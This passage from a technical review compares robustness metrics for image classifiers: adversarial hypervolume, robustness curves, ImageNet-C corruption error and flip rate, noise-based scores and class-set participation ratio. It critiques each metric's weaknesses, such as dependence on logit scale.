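The mean p_y is the same for models A, B and C. Their mean cross-entropies differ, but C's is close to A's and far better than B's, although C makes almost twice as many errors as B.

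The mean p_y sets limits on the error rate. Since p_y is at most 1/2 for an error and at most 1 for a correct prediction, an error rate e and a mean μ satisfy e ≤ 2(1 − μ). With K classes, p_y is also at least 1/K for a correct prediction, so e ≥ 1 − Kμ. With ten classes and a mean of 0.60, the error rate can be anything from 0% to 80%. The mean would have to reach 0.975 to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%.

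### Robustness curves

Robust accuracy counts errors directly, but only at one perturbation budget. Suppose networks D and E each misclassify 10 of 100 images without any attack. For D, the smallest perturbation that causes an error has a maximum norm of 6/255 on 50 of the remaining images and 10/255 on the other 40. For E, the smallest such perturbation is 2/255 on 30 images and 12/255 on 60. D therefore has the higher robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 (90% to 60%), but E has the higher at 8/255 (60% to 40%).

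| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 40% | 60% |
| Average accuracy over budgets up to 8/255 | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Average accuracy over budgets up to 16/255 | 43.8% | 48.8% |

Classifier D is more robust at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and classifier E is more robust at 8/255. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget. It starts at clean accuracy and never rises as the budget grows. The curves for D and E cross at 6/255.

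The average accuracy in the last two rows is the area under the curve divided by the curve's width. An image whose nearest error is at distance d counts as correct up to d, so the area up to a limit ε is the average over all images of the smaller of d and ε. Without a limit, the area is the average distance to the nearest error. The area combines robust accuracy with distance, but the tester still has to choose the limit. D scores higher with a limit of 8/255, while E scores higher with a limit of 16/255.

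In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues quoted RobustBench scores for several CIFAR-10 networks, measured with AutoAttack at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Two networks from 2020 scored 43.21% and 60.04%, and one from 2023 scored 71.07%. The networks could rank differently at a budget of 4/255.

### Adversarial hypervolume

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) adds confidence to the robustness curve. It plots a curve for each image, showing the lowest margin an attack can reach at each perturbation size. The margin is p_y minus the largest other softmax probability. Negative margins count as zero, so the curve drops to zero once an error exists.

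They call the curve the adversarial frontier because no perturbation on it is worse than another in both size and effect. The area under it is the adversarial hypervolume, a term from optimisation with several goals. They approximate it as follows:

1. Divide the budget into ten equal steps.
2. At each of the ten levels, run 20 steps of APGD with the margin as its goal.
3. Record the lowest margin found, or zero if the network misclassifies the image.
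4. Average the ten values for each image, then average over all images.

This equals the total area of ten rectangles, each as high as the curve at its right-hand end. Because the true curve never rises, the rectangles underestimate its area, but by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of levels, and find little change beyond ten. A weak attack can instead cause an overestimate, because its search leaves the margin too high.

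The hypervolume can distinguish networks with nearly equal robust accuracy. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, two small networks had robust accuracies of 76.28% and 76.34%, but hypervolumes of 0.725 and 0.589. The network with the higher hypervolume was trained with Guo and colleagues' own method, which gradually raises the budget during training. Adversarial sparsity can also distinguish networks with equal robust accuracy, but it uses only one budget.

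The first network's higher hypervolume could mean that its errors are farther away or that its correct predictions have larger margins. Larger margins must explain at least part of the difference. The share of images that survive at any level lies between robust accuracy and clean accuracy, which was 93.50% for the first network and 90.57% for the second. Dividing the hypervolumes by these bounds gives an average surviving margin of at least 0.775 for the first network and at most 0.771 for the second.

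### The return of logit scale

Guo and colleagues normalise their confidence scores with softmax and describe no correction for temperature, so the hypervolume depends on the scale of the logits.

With two classes and a logit margin m, the margin between the probabilities is (1 − exp(−m)) / (1 + exp(−m)). Suppose m falls in a straight line from 4 at the original image to 0 at the edge of the budget:

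| Logits multiplied by | Area under the frontier | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | The full budget |
| 1 | 0.66 | The full budget |
| 10 | 0.97 | The full budget |

The three classifiers give the same answer to every input. As the multiplier grows, every positive margin approaches 1, and the hypervolume approaches the area under the robustness curve. As the multiplier shrinks, the hypervolume approaches zero. A developer could therefore raise the score without changing any of the classifier's errors.

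In Guo and colleagues' own experiments, removing artificially generated images from the training data cut one network's robust accuracy from 54.70% to 40.84% under the maximum norm, but raised its hypervolume from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that testers need both measures.

They also write that the two measures are generally consistent. The measures are consistent when comparing ordinary with adversarial training. Under the maximum norm, an ordinary network had a hypervolume of 0.061, and nine adversarially trained ones had hypervolumes between 0.364 and 0.499. Among those nine, however, the rank correlation between robust accuracy and hypervolume is only 0.03, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The network with the highest robust accuracy, 72.35%, came seventh by hypervolume, just behind a much smaller network with a robust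 accuracy of 57.13%.

The hypervolume was meant partly to detect the small benefits of weak defences such as JPEG compression. In the tests, JPEG compression and two other ways of simplifying the image raised robust accuracy under the maximum norm from zero to between 1.61% and 5.91%, but all three lowered the hypervolume. The JPEG result is also hard to believe, because if 3.19% of images were still classified correctly at the full attack budget, as reported, a hypervolume of 0.0001 would require those images' margins to average less than half a percentage point.

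The attack Guo and colleagues used on ImageNet was probably too weak. It left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 26.98% accuracy, whereas Salvatore and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A weak attack would also explain why the ordinary network's hypervolume, 0.309, almost equalled the 0.310 of an adversarially trained one.

The area under the robustness curve needs the same series of attacks as the hypervolume but does not depend on logit scale. It seems the better default, with the hypervolume as a supplement for testers who also want to measure confidence.

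### Corruption error and flip rate

Hypervolume and robust accuracy both describe the worst perturbation an attack can find. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a standard test for ordinary damage. The data set applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity.

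Some corruptions make images much harder to recognise than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide the tested network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For corruption c,

CE_c = (E_1,c + … + E_5,c) / (A_1,c + … + A_5,c),

where E is the tested network's error rate at each severity and A is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, usually in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

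A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative mCE removes this advantage by subtracting each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images, then dividing the result by the same difference for AlexNet. It measures how much accuracy a network loses to corruption, relative to how much AlexNet loses.

The ImageNet-P data set turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change very slightly, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different predictions. For noise, which doesn't build up from frame to frame, each frame is compared with the clean image instead. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate averages this over ten kinds of change.

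| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more. The five newer networks rank in the same order on all three robustness measures, but the measures don't always agree. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the older VGG networks did worse than ResNets on corrupted images but were sometimes at least as stable from frame to frame.

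"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" states that any network could serve as the reference for mean corruption error (mCE), but the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the reference has error rates of 40% and 80% on two corruptions. A network with error rates of 20% and 60% gets an mCE of 62.5, and one with 30% and 48% gets 67.5. The first has the better (lower) mCE, although its average error rate is 40% and the second's is 39%. Dividing by the error rates of AlexNet, the paper's reference, gives more weight to the corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

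The flip rate and the relative mCE give a perfect score of zero to a classifier that answers "cat" to everything. A persistent error also barely affects the flip rate. If a prediction goes wrong at the second of 31 frames and stays wrong, there is one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3.3%. ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% when pictures changed gradually in size, so its answers must often have changed more than once in a sequence.

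Hendrycks and Dietterich chose not to measure stability with class probabilities because networks differ in calibration. The flip rate is therefore unaffected by logit scale, which distorts the hypervolume.

A model that is stable under ordinary changes to its input can still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence that stronger attacks had already defeated, cut a ResNet-50's flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P.

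The scores in the table describe networks from before 2020 and are a poor guide to current ones. Later in 2019, *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* reported significant improvements on both data sets. Researchers also changed the formulas in later papers, so anyone comparing models across papers would have to convert the scores first. *NoisyMix* (2022) gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C but still divides the flip probability by AlexNet's. *RobustART* (2021) reports one minus the mCE, and the negative of the flip probability without dividing by AlexNet's.

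### Scores based on random noise

Two newer proposals measure how a network responds to random noise instead of running attacks. They would save a lot of computation if they predicted robustness well.

*NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes the neuron cover change rate. They record the outputs of selected neurons for an image, add small random noise to the image, and measure how much those outputs change. A smaller change should mean a more robust network.

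They tested this on three networks for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results under PGD and random noise were:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0% | 93.49% |
| On PGD examples | 87.25% | 47.19% | 87.24% |
| Mądry's method | 87.14% | 47.32% | 87.08% |

The ordinary network had the highest change rate on both data sets, and the network trained with Mądry's method had a slightly lower rate than the third network. This matches the order of accuracy under PGD. But three networks can be ordered in only six ways, so an unrelated measure would match the order on each data set by chance one time in six. The two robust CIFAR-10 networks also differ by only 0.13 points under PGD. The test therefore mainly shows that the change rate separates an ordinary network from adversarially trained ones.

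The change rate doesn't even predict accuracy under random noise on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary network did best. PRBench found the same advantage for ordinary training over PGD training when the noise was small. Neuron outputs also have an arbitrary scale. In a ReLU network, a developer can multiply a layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. The network's predictions stay the same, but that layer's outputs and their changes become ten times larger.

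Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box, add Gaussian noise to the test inputs many times, and compute the mean squared error each time. Their robustness value θ is the smallest number that this error stays below with 95% probability. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which with two classes is the average of (1 − p_y)², where p_y is the predicted probability of the correct class. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score depends on logit scale and can be low even when the network misclassifies many inputs by small margins.

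They then divide θ by the network's error without noise and plot the result against the size of the noise. This division makes accurate networks look fragile. Their digit classifier had a Brier score of 0.014 without noise, which doubled when the noise was 0.15 times each pixel's usual variation. The doubled score was still only about a quarter of the 0.106 that a network predicting heart disease scored without noise. The heart-disease network's score never doubled, even with noise as large as the usual variation.

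Levene and Harris also fit an S-shaped curve to each plot, remove the curve's lowest and highest levels, and rank the curves by shape. A network that predicts cancer deaths came first of five, although its error doubled sooner than any other's. The heart-disease network came fourth. Because this ranking ignores how much the error grows, it is not much use for choosing a robust system.

Each of the five networks performs a different task, so the experiment doesn't test whether the measure can be used to choose between networks for the same task. Levene and Harris also don't compare the measure with attacks. The value θ is still a reasonable estimate of how much a particular kind of noise can harm a particular network.

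### The dimension of a class

Salvatore and colleagues summarise a network by the set of all images that it assigns to a particular class with a probability above 0.9. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in almost every direction of image space, any picture will be close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the class probability passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and compute the variance of the resulting images along their principal directions. If these variances are λ_1 to λ_D, the participation ratio is

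(λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²).

The number of effective dimensions equals D when all D variances are the same and 1 when only one is above zero. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)² / (4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18, or 2 effective dimensions.

On CIFAR-10, real photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 10. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary network, and about 250 for the most robust networks. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench rose. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet with a threshold of 0.8. This validation is much stronger than that for the neuron cover change rate, because it covers many levels of robustness and uses scores from an established set of attacks.

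Averaging over classes hides large differences between them. In the network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

The sampling method may explain part of the correlation. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat with 90% confidence, the resulting images are still almost pure noise, and their ratio stays high. The ratio may then mainly reflect how far the search moved from the initial noise. Salvatore and colleagues report that this distance shrinks towards zero as the ratio rises. They present the distance as a separate prediction of their theory, but the two results may not be independent evidence.

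The fixed threshold is another concern because ordinary networks often exceed 0.9 confidence on real pictures, while robust ones usually fall well short. Robust networks therefore reach the threshold only on images they classify more confidently than most photographs. Multiplying a robust network's logits by a large number would enlarge its set and make the search from noise stop sooner, without changing any prediction. Setting each threshold at the network's own typical confidence on real pictures would test how much of the correlation depends on the fixed threshold.
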